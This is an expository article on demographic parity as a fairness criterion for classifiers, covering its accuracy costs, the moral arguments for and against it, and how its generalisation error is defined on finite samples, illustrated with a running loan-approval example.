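# Demographic parity and the generalisation error of fairness in supervised learning

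## What demographic parity requires of a classifier

Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. For example, a bank that approves or rejects loan applications would have to approve the same share of male applicants as female applicants. The literature also calls this criterion statistical parity or independence. It is one of several group fairness criteria, which compare how whole groups are treated but do not determine how any particular person is treated.

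A bank can check demographic parity on the past applicants whose records it used to build the model. But the model's decisions will mostly affect future applicants, and a model that accepts two groups equally often in the old records may not do so among new applicants. The generalisation error of fairness is the difference between the gap in acceptance rates in the old records and the gap among new applicants. Its name and much of its mathematics come from an older problem, the generalisation error of accuracy.

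### Supervised learning and generalisation

Supervised learning builds a prediction rule from examples whose correct answers are known. In the loan case, each example is one person. The features, X, are the rule's inputs, here income, debts and years in the current job. The label, Y, is the outcome to predict, say 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The sensitive attribute, T, is the person's group, coded 0 or 1, and may or may not be one of the features. The rule is called the model, or the classifier when its output is a category, and Ŷ is its prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions agree well with the labels in a training sample of n people.

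That sample comes from a population that nobody can observe directly. In practice the population is everyone the model might be applied to. In theory it is a probability distribution over triples of features, group and label, and each person in the sample is an independent draw from it.

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. A loss function scores a prediction against the label, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a model is its average loss over the population, and its empirical risk is its average loss over the sample. With the 0-or-1 loss, both are error rates. The generalisation error is the distance between the risk and the empirical risk.

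That distance can be large. Suppose a bank stores the name of every past applicant who repaid, approves exactly those names and refuses everyone else. Its empirical risk is zero. If 42% of new applicants would repay, the bank wrongly refuses all of them, so its risk is 42%, and it could not detect this from its results on the old data. A model that does better on its training data than on new data is usually said to overfit. Large neural networks can memorise in a similar way when data are scarce.

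For a model fixed in advance, the two averages differ only by chance, and the differences average out over many samples. The systematic difference comes from training, which picks a model that happens to do well on one particular sample. One can either estimate the generalisation error by testing the model on held-out data, which was not used to fit it, or prove a bound. A typical bound fixes a small number δ, such as 0.05, and guarantees that for all but a fraction δ of possible training samples, the generalisation error stays below a quantity that shrinks as n grows.

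### The criterion in its exact and approximate forms

In symbols, demographic parity is the statement that Ŷ and T are independent. When the prediction is a yes or a no, that reduces to

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | T = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | T = 1),

which is to say equal acceptance rates. Another way to read it is that among the people the bank accepts, each group has the same share as it has among the people who applied. Learning that somebody got a loan then gives no clue to which group they belong to.

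The running example is a bank with 1,000 applicants, 600 with T = 0 and 400 with T = 1. In the T = 0 group, 300 people (50%) would repay a loan, and in the T = 1 group, 120 people (30%) would. These percentages are the groups' base rates. For now, the 1,000 applicants are the entire population, so there is no sampling error. A perfect classifier approves exactly the 420 people who would repay. Its acceptance rates are therefore 50% and 30%, so it fails demographic parity.

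The most common measure of how far a classifier is from demographic parity is the absolute difference between the two acceptance rates, called the population parity gap, which is 0.20 here. A classifier approximately satisfies the criterion at a given tolerance, such as 0.05, if its gap is no larger than that tolerance. For more than two groups or possible outcomes, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, use the largest difference over all pairs of groups and all outcomes.

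The alternative is a ratio, the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher, where 1 means parity. The perfect classifier scores 0.6. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the fairness-measuring software library Fairlearn, offers both forms, and the two can rank classifiers differently. Acceptance rates of 4% and 1% give a difference of only 0.03, far smaller than the bank's 0.20, but a ratio of 0.25, much further from parity than 0.6. American employment regulators use a ratio, in the four-fifths rule. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, chose the difference because it is the numerator in a standard statistical test of two proportions, but conceded that the case for a ratio is about as good. They also kept the sign of the difference, which most later definitions drop, so a classifier that reverses the advantage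 gets a negative score.

The idea of imposing independence on a classifier goes back to the workshop paper *Building classifiers with independency constraints* by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009). They posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, proposed two methods and tested them on data. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) then formally defined statistical parity for classifiers that may decide partly at random. Their definition includes a tolerance, which they called the bias. They thought statistical parity was inadequate on its own as a notion of fairness, for moral reasons.

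### What the definition leaves out

The definition of demographic parity does not use the label Y. A bank can therefore compute its parity gap on the day it makes its decisions, years before it learns who repaid. However, the criterion does not require the decisions to be good. A bank satisfies demographic parity exactly if it tosses a coin for every applicant or refuses everyone.

The definition also doesn't restrict which features the model uses, and deleting T from the inputs does not secure parity. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) point out in *Metrizing Fairness* that the rest of what an institution knows about a person is typically enough to infer T with high reliability. In the bank's case, if the remaining features predict repayment perfectly, the classifier reproduces the gap of 0.20 without using T.

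Equal base rates don't guarantee that the most accurate classifier satisfies demographic parity either. Rychener and colleagues construct a counterexample, and the following numbers give another. In one group, 80% of people have a 52.5% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. In the other group, 80% have a 45% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. Both base rates are exactly 50%, but the most accurate rule accepts anyone whose chance is above one half, so it accepts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The acceptance rate depends on how the chances are spread around the cut-off, while the base rate is only their average.

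Equalised odds, the best-known rival criterion, does use the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as independence of Ŷ and T among people with the same Y. For yes-or-no decisions, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default. A perfect classifier always satisfies this, since it accepts everyone who would repay and no one who would default. Neither criterion implies the other, although Fairlearn describes equalised odds as stricter than demographic parity. The bank's perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but has a parity gap of 0.20. If the bank instead accepts half of each group, choosing as well as it can, it satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds. In the larger group it accepts exactly the 300 who would repay. In the smaller group it has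 200 loans to give and only 120 people who would repay, so it also accepts 80 of the 280 who would default. The false positive rates are therefore 0% and 29%.

### Scores and cut-offs

Many models output a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment, and somebody later applies a cut-off to turn it into a yes or a no. Demographic parity has two versions for scores, and they are not equivalent.

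Full independence means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the share of people scoring above any cut-off z is the same in both. Rychener and colleagues define an approximate version in which the two shares may differ by at most a tolerance ε at every cut-off. The weaker version, mean parity, requires only that the average scores be equal.

Suppose everybody in one group scores 0.5, while in the other group half the people score 0 and half score 1. Both groups average 0.5, so mean parity holds. With a cut-off of 0.6, the bank accepts nobody from the first group and 50% of the second. With a cut-off of 0.4, it accepts everybody from the first group and still 50% of the second. No cut-off between 0 and 1 gives the two groups equal acceptance rates.

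For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its acceptance rate averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The difference between two groups' means is therefore the average signed difference in their acceptance rates. In the example, the first group's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher at every cut-off below 0.5 and 50 points lower at every cut-off above it, so the differences cancel. Because the gap in means is an average, it cannot exceed the largest gap at a single cut-off. Independence therefore implies mean parity, and a small gap at every cut-off implies a small gap in means, but neither converse holds.

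Mean parity is enough in two cases. If the predictions are already 0 or 1, the mean is the acceptance rate. If the bank uses the score as the probability of acceptance, so that a person who scores 0.7 is accepted with probability 0.7, equal means again give equal acceptance rates. In other cases, it is worth checking which version of parity a paper uses. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces demographic parity as independence of Ŷ and T, but then studies a difference of (slightly smoothed) mean predictions. For a model with continuous scores, a guarantee about that difference does not carry over to decisions made by applying a cut-off to the scores.

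### The cost in accuracy when base rates differ

When base rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so any classifier that satisfies parity must make mistakes. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) worked out the minimum error.

Start with a single group. If a classifier accepts 45% of a group whose base rate is 50%, it must have got at least 5% of that group wrong, because a group's acceptance rate can only move away from its base rate through mistakes: a wrong acceptance pushes it up and a wrong refusal pushes it down. They may offset each other, so the error rate can be larger than the distance between acceptance rate and base rate, but never smaller. Now think of four points on a line, the two base rates and the two acceptance rates. To get from one base rate to the other by way of the acceptance rates takes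 three steps: from the first base rate to the first group's acceptance rate, across to the second group's acceptance rate, and on to the second base rate. The outer steps are no longer than the two groups' error rates and the middle step is the parity gap. Together they must cover at least the direct distance. Hence

error rate of group 0 + error rate of group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap.

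Under exact parity, the bank's error rates for the two groups sum to at least 0.20, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the bank tolerates a gap of 0.05, the sum must still be at least 0.15. The proof makes no assumptions about the model or its training, so a larger network or a bigger sample cannot bring the sum below this limit.

The inequality gives only a lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates, and real classifiers can be well above it. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on the Adult data, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. A network with no fairness penalty had a parity gap of 0.189, which gives a lower limit of 0.008, but its error rates summed to 0.275. Under the heaviest penalty, the gap fell to 0.028, the limit rose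 to 0.169 and the sum rose to 0.360. Most of the error in both networks had other causes, chiefly that census answers do not determine income. The sum still rose as the parity gap fell, as the inequality would lead one to expect.

The inequality counts both groups equally. A bank that cares about its total number of mistakes counts people, and then the group sizes decide where the mistakes go. Xian and colleagues give the exact minimum for the case where the features determine the label: take each group's distance from its base rate to the common acceptance rate, weight it by the group's share of the population, and choose the acceptance rate that makes the sum smallest. For the bank, if q is the common acceptance rate, the total error is

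0.6 × |0.5 − q| + 0.4 × |0.3 − q|.

As q rises from 30% to 50%, this falls steadily, because each step moves the larger group closer to its base rate and only the smaller group further from its own. It rises as q moves below 30% or above 50%.

| Share of each group accepted | Wrongly refused, larger group | Wrongly accepted, smaller group | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 12% |
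| 40% | 60 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 10% |
| 42% | 48 of 600 | 48 of 400 | 9.6% |
| 50% | 0 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 8% |

In every row the two groups' error rates sum to exactly 0.20, so all four classifiers meet Zhao and Gordon's limit. The overall error rate is lowest in the last row, at 8%, where the bank accepts half of each group. All 80 mistakes are then loans to members of the smaller group who will default, so that group's error rate is 20% and the larger group's is zero. If the smaller group had the higher base rate, the way to reach parity with the fewest mistakes would be to refuse qualified members of it. The smaller the group, the less its mistakes add to the overall rate. For a group that makes up 5% of the applicants, an error rate of 20% adds one percentage point.

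Kamiran and Calders had derived the same figures another way. They proved that, starting from a perfect classifier, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is the reduction in the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share. Closing a gap of 0.20 therefore lowers accuracy by at least 0.4 × 0.20, or 8%, and closing half of it lowers accuracy by at least 4%. If the bank has a fixed budget of 420 loans, it must keep the overall acceptance rate at 42%, and the multiplier becomes twice the product of the two groups' shares, which gives the 9.6% in the table.

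Real labels are never perfectly predictable, which changes how many mistakes parity adds. Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying. Refusing her is a mistake with probability 0.45 and accepting her is a mistake with probability 0.55, so accepting her instead of refusing her adds 0.10 expected mistakes. If the bank's 80 extra acceptances were all people like her, they would add 8 expected mistakes, compared with 80 in the perfectly predictable case. Xian and colleagues give an exact formula for the minimum error, which depends on how each group's true chances of repayment are distributed. Kamiran and Calders found on census income data that, with three kinds of classifier, changing the least certain decisions first reduced accuracy considerably less than changing decisions at random.

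These minimum figures assume that the classifier can use T when making predictions and, in effect, apply different standards to the two groups. Kamiran and Calders considered this unacceptable in many applications because an institution may be held legally accountable for treating people differently by group. They therefore used their optimum only as a target for methods that use T during training but not afterwards. A classifier without access to T can do no better than the minimum and will often do worse.

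"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded label, which may be a poor stand-in for what the institution wants to know. Rychener and colleagues construct a small example in which the recorded label depends on T but the true outcome does not. Imposing exact parity in this example raises the error against the recorded label from 35% to 40% but lowers the error against the true outcome from 40% to 30%.

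## Moral arguments for and against demographic parity

When a bank's records are wrong about who would repay, some of the "errors" that demographic parity causes are corrections. Whether a bank should give up any accuracy for parity is a moral question, and the evidence on it is mostly arguments and invented cases. One good counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. An institution that satisfies parity but treats people unfairly would refute the claim that parity guarantees fairness, and a fair rule that violates parity would refute the claim that fairness always requires it. But a counterexample does not show how closely real lending or hiring resembles the invented case.

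### Unfair treatment that parity allows

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples in which parity holds but the outcome is, in their view, blatantly unfair to individuals. In one, which they called reduced utility, an organisation wants to recruit the most talented students. The culture of one group steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while the other group's culture does the reverse. If the organisation selects for economics in both groups, it can recruit an equal share of each and still choose the less talented students from the first. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, since the same choice of subject indicates different levels of talent in the two groups.

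Later authors often use the label "reduced utility" for something else. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) uses it to mean that parity, as an extra constraint, lowers what an institution can achieve. In the original example, however, an organisation that understood both cultures could choose well from each group while maintaining parity.

The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an institution deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. The bank from the previous section could lend to half of each group, but give the smaller group's 200 loans to some of its 280 members who will default. The bank could then cite the losses as a reason to stop lending to the group. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates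 to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

Their last example, subset targeting, works because parity between two groups does not guarantee parity between parts of those groups. An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of both groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who almost certainly don't in the other. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to the first group. In the same way, a bank could accept half of all men and half of all women while refusing every woman with children.

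Dwork and colleagues did not think parity worthless, but their own main requirement was that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. It needs a publicly agreed distance d between any two people, from 0 to 1, that reflects how much they differ for the task at hand. If M(x) stands for the probabilities of the various outcomes for person x, the requirement is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of a loan. The authors proved that the largest parity gap this rule can permit equals a distance between the two groups as wholes, namely the smallest average distance over which one would have to move people to turn one group's profile into the other's. When the groups are alike, treating similar people similarly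 therefore brings parity with it. When they differ a lot, it doesn't.

Dwork and colleagues also showed what can go wrong without parity. In their example, 10 of 100 people belong to a minority. Nine people in the minority and nine in the majority have low credit scores, and an advertiser shows those 18 people a worse loan offer than everyone else. This respects the similarity rule, but an advertiser hostile to the minority can replace the worse offer with an insulting message, which drives away nine of the 10 minority customers and only nine of the 90 others. For such cases, they proposed requiring parity between the groups and keeping the similarity rule within each group. They relaxed the rule between groups but didn't drop it. Their method matches minority members to majority members so that the total distance between matched people is as small as possible, and bases their treatment on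 those matches. They said that respecting distances between the groups in this way protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an institution deliberately selects the wrong members of the minority.

*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) gives the related answer that an institution should look for the most useful decisions that satisfy parity, which rules out careless or malicious selection. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* adds that people should keep their rank order within their own group. Both answers assume that the institution can identify the strongest members of each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out that a classifier may accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other without any ill intent, because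 it had little or no training data on the second group. In that case, optimising harder on the same data would not help.

### The perfect predictor

Another objection, from Hardt, Price and Srebro, has probably done more damage to parity's reputation. When base rates differ, parity rules out the perfect classifier, whereas their own criterion, equalised odds, always allows it. They thought a perfect classifier "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it only predicts what will actually happen. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) still raises this objection, noting that enforcing independence can give groups with different levels of "merit" the same expected outcome.

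The strength of the objection that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor depends on why the groups differ. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) raises the objection only for cases where the dependence between the true label and the group is itself unobjectionable. Suppose members of one group default more often because lenders have always charged them higher interest. A perfect predictor would then carry the effect of that treatment into new decisions, and its accuracy would not show that the result was fair. The same survey adds that a perfect predictor may be unattainable anyway, but this is a weaker reply, because parity can also exclude the best of the imperfect classifiers.

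Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reviewed the arguments of both papers and found the case against independence "rather weak". He also argued that independence plays a distinctive role in considerations of fairness. His verdict is partly convincing. The three examples from Dwork and colleagues count against parity as a complete account of fairness, but they are compatible with requiring it alongside other criteria. Subset targeting is a problem for any criterion that compares only two whole groups, including equalised odds. The perfect predictor objection is more serious because it casts doubt on whether parity is desirable at all, which depends on where the difference between the groups comes from.

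### Biased measurements and unequal lives

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, traced much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about measurement. They distinguished the construct space, the qualities on which an institution would like to base a decision, from the observed space, the data it has. For example, a college may care about intelligence or grit (perseverance towards a goal), but it has only test scores or answers to a questionnaire.

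Nobody can inspect the construct space, so one has to assume something about it. The assumption that Friedler and colleagues called "what you see is what you get" is that the data represent the relevant qualities accurately, up to a small error, so an institution can be fair by treating people with similar data similarly. The assumption they called "we're all equal" is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, whatever the data show. They cited research that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, function differently for African American students. A college that accepts this research and assumes equality will treat a group difference in scores as an artefact of the test.

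Friedler and colleagues proved that under the premise that "we're all equal", mechanisms that equalise group outcomes guarantee non-discrimination. Discrimination here is a technical term, meaning roughly that the path from true qualities to decisions distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. If the groups start close together in their true qualities and end close together in the decisions they receive, nothing in between can have pushed them far apart. The moral argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the premise is true. They also showed that if the groups do differ and biased data exaggerate the difference, equalising outcomes discriminates against the group that truly performs better.

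Even when the premise is true, parity can give a group its proper share of loans and leave most of the individual mistakes in place. Suppose half of each group at the bank would repay, but the records wrongly mark 80 good payers in the smaller group as defaulters, so its recorded base rate is 30%. Parity at 50% gives that group 200 loans, the number of its members who would repay, but it does not identify the 80 who were wrongly marked. If the bank picks 80 people at random from the 280 with bad records, about 23 of them will be good payers. The other 57 loans go to people who will default, and 57 good payers still go without.

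Data can rarely settle which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who arrest members of one group much more often than members of another for the same crime. Recorded reoffending is then higher in the first group even if actual reoffending is equal, and actual reoffending usually can't be measured.

Friedler and colleagues also allowed a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ at the moment of decision, but for reasons outside people's control, and the institution should treat them as if they did not. They saw no need for a separate axiom, because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, thought the two readings need separate moral arguments. People are born with some potential, develop abilities, and then have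 those abilities measured. Measurement bias enters at the last step. Hertweck and colleagues use the term "life's bias" for bias that enters earlier, when schools, family income or stereotypes lead people with equal potential to develop different abilities.

Their illustration, taken from the fairness researcher Reuben Binns, supposes that women's credit histories look worse than men's. The records may be misleading because lenders were more lenient with men who paid late. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder. The records would then be accurate, but the difference may still be unjust. Either way, an individual woman is not responsible for the cause. This suggests a natural rule that an institution should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias accounts for the difference between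 them.

Because the rule uses the word "unjust", applying it requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them, so they would object to the advantage children gain when their parents read them bedtime stories. On a rival view, this advantage is never unjust, even if bedtime reading is more common in some cultures than in others, and it gives no reason to enforce parity.

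Hertweck and colleagues then argued that even this rule fails in both directions. In their first case, a severe congenital disorder would naturally affect two groups equally often, but discrimination has kept one group poor, so more of its mothers live near polluting factories and more of its children develop the disorder. A prenatal treatment prevents it but causes recurrent migraine, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The poorer group receives the treatment more often, which violates parity, and the cause is plainly unjust. Yet no one has a complaint about the decisions, because everyone who gets the treatment is better off with it and everyone else is better off without it. Moving towards parity would require at least one wrong decision, which would leave someone worse off.

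In the other case, a rescue drone saves more people per flight after a flood in the crowded city, where one group mostly lives, than in the suburbs, where the other group mostly lives. A policy that maximises lives saved might give city dwellers ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argued that even if no injustice explains who lives where, everyone needs rescue equally and should have the same prospects of it. They conceded that this case is less robust, and that a good policy would compromise between equal prospects and the total number of lives saved.

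Lending falls between the two cases. A loan that someone cannot repay may harm the borrower, much as the treatment would harm a healthy child. But many of the people a bank refuses would rather have had the loan, so a bank, unlike the doctors, can seldom claim that no one has reason to want a different decision. Hertweck and colleagues concluded that the origin of a group difference is not enough to settle the matter, and that one must also consider how the decisions distribute benefits and harms.

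### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued against a family of fairness criteria with one example. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

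| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads, if results match the labels | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The base rates are equal, but the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B, a parity gap of 0.10. Hedden argued that the algorithm is still perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms, uses the one clearly relevant feature, and can be expected to predict better than any other. It violates demographic parity and nine other statistical criteria, including equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so Hedden inferred that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. Of his eleven criteria, the example leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement. Calibration requires, for example, that 60%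 of the people with a risk score of 0.6 in each group turn out positive.

Hedden's coin example adds less to the case against demographic parity than to the case against the other criteria. He describes parity as already widely rejected, because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. The example does provide a new, morally uncomplicated case in which parity fails even though base rates are equal. Hedden asks whether predictions are unfair to individuals in virtue of their group membership, whereas people usually demand parity in decisions that allocate something valuable. He replied that any fairness requirement on predictions should apply whether or not anyone acts on them, and that attaching payoffs to the coins would not make the algorithm unfair.

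He still accepted that there is sometimes good reason to modify a fair algorithm to combat social inequities, but he preferred to use other measures where possible. For example, a city that worries about the effect of a congestion charge on poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax. A supporter of parity who sees it as a corrective policy, rather than a test of whether an algorithm is fair, can accept nearly all of this.

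Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a conclusion about coins need not carry over to people. One obvious difference is that each coin in the example is labelled with its true chance, while a bank has to estimate an applicant's chance from other people's records. Hedden had granted that the rooms are unrealistic, since room membership is not a basis for historical oppression and does not influence people's features. He maintained that a single counterexample, realistic or not, refutes a claim of necessity. This is logically correct, but it does not rule out the weaker claim that parity is necessary in certain kinds of decision.

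Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, accepts that each criterion has counterexamples, both as a necessary and as a sufficient condition for fairness. He proposes treating a satisfied criterion as potential evidence of fairness and a violated one as potential evidence of unfairness, with the weight of the evidence depending on the task and on background knowledge. His worked examples are false positive rates and calibration, but the account covers statistical criteria generally. It is compatible with Hedden's view that a violation may be a sign that an algorithm relies on group membership or on a proxy for it.

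### Long-run rates or actual outcomes

These arguments all compare acceptance rates between groups, but some mean each applicant's chance of acceptance and others mean the share of applicants actually accepted. Suppose the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant, with 600 applicants in one group and 400 in the other. Everyone has a 50% chance of a loan, yet the groups' actual acceptance rates will differ by about 2.6 percentage points on average, by luck. One could argue that the rule satisfies parity and the gap doesn't matter morally, or that the group with the lower rate has lost something that matters.

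Hedden stated all his criteria in terms of expected percentages, because chance alone can make an algorithm satisfy a criterion in expectation and violate it in actual frequencies, or the other way round. When probabilities and frequencies differ, he wrote in a footnote, only the probabilities matter for the fairness of the algorithm. Dwork and colleagues defined their set of individuals as real people but compared probabilities of outcomes, so the coin-tossing bank satisfies their definition exactly. They noted that an institution may see only a subsample of the people it cares about and must then also extend its classifier to the rest. Hardt, Price and Srebro assumed that the relevant rates are known, because samples can estimate them very accurately when the groups are reasonably balanced. In the drone case, Hertweck and colleagues asked for equal prospects of rescue, which are also probabilities,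 but their medical case depends on what each person actually receives.

The distinction also affects Hedden's own example, although this is an inference that goes beyond his text. Because people enter the rooms at random, the probability of a prediction of heads is 55% in both rooms, and the algorithm satisfies demographic parity in the long run over such assignments. The gap of 0.10 is specific to these particular 40 people. If one splits the same 40 at random into two rooms of 20, a gap of at least 0.10 appears about three times in four. The example therefore refutes the claim that a fair algorithm must have equal rates among the people at hand, but not the claim that it must have equal rates in the long run. One could change the example so that room A always receives the more lopsided coins, but then a coin's label would be correlated with the room, and Hedden relied on the absence of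 any robust correlation to make the algorithm's fairness obvious.

If the moral claim concerns long-run rates, a gap in a sample is only evidence about those rates. A gap of 0.10 between two groups of 20 people is weak evidence that the long-run rates differ, while the same gap between two groups of 50,000 would be very strong evidence. The absence of a gap in the training data may be weak evidence that the long-run rates are equal, even in a large sample, if training adjusted the model until the gap disappeared.

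If the moral claim concerns actual outcomes, a gap among the people an institution judges matters in itself, even when luck produced it. But those people are usually not the ones in the training data. A bank's past applicants, for example, received their decisions long ago from a loan officer or an older model, so the new model's gap on their records never affected them. The exception is an institution that fits a rule to a fixed pool of candidates and then uses it to choose among them. On this view, the later effects of decisions on people's lives also matter, and acceptance rates may be a poor guide to those effects. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistics usually have only a "nebulous relationship" to what happens to people.

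On either view, then, a model's parity gap on its training data usually matters only as evidence. Someone who cares about long-run rates wants a small population parity gap and can disregard chance differences among new applicants in any one year, while someone who cares about outcomes has to count those differences too. Chance differences occur even under a rule with no population gap, and they tend to be larger when one of the groups is small.

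## How fairness risk and its generalisation error are defined

Laakom and colleagues define the generalisation error of fairness using the fairness-population risk, which is the average gap a model shows in new samples of the same size as the training sample. Despite its name, this risk differs from the population parity gap because it includes chance differences among new applicants, and the two can be far apart in small samples. For example, a model that accepts both groups equally often in the long run can still have a fairness-population risk of 0.07 and a positive generalisation error.

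### The gap in a sample

Take a sample S of n people, n0 of them with T = 0 and n1 with T = 1. Write w for the model, or more exactly for the internal numbers that training has set, and f(w, x) for its prediction about a person with features x. The prediction lies between 0 and 1 and may be a decision or a score. The empirical fairness risk is

L(w, S) = | (sum of f(w, x) over people with T = 0) / (n0 + 2) − (sum of f(w, x) over people with T = 1) / (n1 + 2) |.

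For yes-or-no decisions, each sum is the number of people accepted. If a bank accepts 25 of 50 people in one group and 15 of 50 in the other, the risk is 25/52 − 15/52, or 0.192. Without the 2 added to each denominator, the fractions would be the groups' acceptance rates, and their difference would be the ordinary gap of 0.20.

Laakom and colleagues add the 2s to avoid dividing by zero when a random sample contains nobody from one of the groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, this happens in about 37% of samples of 100 people. An empty group has no mean, so the average gap over all possible samples would be undefined. With the 2s, an empty group counts as having a mean of zero.

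This smoothing pulls every group's mean towards zero, and it pulls small groups harder. A group of 50 keeps 96% of its mean and a group of 10 keeps only 83%. Suppose the groups have 990 and 10 members and the model accepts 30% of each. The smoothed means are 297/992 = 0.299 and 3/12 = 0.250, so the empirical fairness risk is about 0.049 although the acceptance rates are equal. In general, if both groups have the same mean prediction m, smoothing alone creates a gap of

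m × 2|n0 − n1| / ((n0 + 2)(n1 + 2)).

This is zero for groups of equal size and grows with m. A model that accepts all 1,000 people satisfies parity exactly, but its risk is 0.165. The risk also depends on which outcome the bank codes as 1. If the bank codes refusals as 1, the model that accepts 30% of each group refuses 70% of each, and its risk rises from 0.049 to 0.115, although the plain gap is zero under both codings.

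Smoothing can also shrink a real difference. If the model accepts four of the 10 people in the small group, the plain gap is 0.10 but the smoothed gap is only 0.034. If it accepts two of them, the plain gap is again 0.10 but the smoothed gap is 0.133. A training method that drove the smoothed gap to zero in this sample would therefore have to favour the small group slightly, giving it a mean prediction of 0.36 against 0.30 for the large one. (A more common kind of smoothing also adds 1 to each numerator, which pulls the means towards one half instead of zero.)

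The effect of smoothing is negligible when both groups are large. With groups of 600 and 400 people and an acceptance rate of 30% in each, smoothing creates a gap of 0.0005.

### The gap in new samples

Now keep the model w fixed and imagine drawing new samples S′ of n people from the population, over and over. The fairness-population risk is the average of their empirical risks:

F(w) = E[ L(w, S′) ].

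In Laakom and colleagues' notation, this average is over the distribution of whole samples of n people, so it depends on n. "Fresh-sample fairness risk" is a clearer name for it. The new samples vary in which people they contain and in how many come from each group.

In the same notation, the population parity gap is

Δ(w) = | E[f(w, X) | T = 0] − E[f(w, X) | T = 1] |.

Δ(w) averages over the whole population of each group and then takes the absolute value of the difference, whereas F(w) takes the absolute value within each sample and then averages. The order matters because differences in opposite directions cancel only when averaged with their signs. If half of all samples favour one group by 0.1 and the other half favour the other group by 0.1, the average signed difference is zero, but the average absolute difference is 0.1. The mean of an absolute value is always at least as large as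 the absolute value of the mean, so without smoothing F(w) is never below Δ(w).

Suppose a sample contains 50 people from each group, and the true acceptance rate is 30% in both. Each group's observed rate has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 50 = 0.0042. The difference between the two rates has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about 0.092. Because the difference is roughly normal and centred on zero, its average distance from zero is about 0.8 standard deviations. The expected observed gap is therefore about 0.073, or 0.070 after smoothing, and all of it is excess because the true gap is zero.

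The excess shrinks when the true gap is larger, because chance then rarely reverses the direction of the difference. The following figures are for 50 people per group and use the same normal approximation.

| True acceptance rates | Population parity gap | Expected sample gap, plain means | Expected sample gap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 30% and 35% | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
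| 30% and 40% | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.194 |

The difference F(w) − Δ(w) is the finite-sample bias. Chance raises it, and smoothing also changes it, lowering it when the groups are equally large. In the last row, chance adds almost nothing and smoothing takes away 4%, so the fresh-sample risk is slightly below the true gap.

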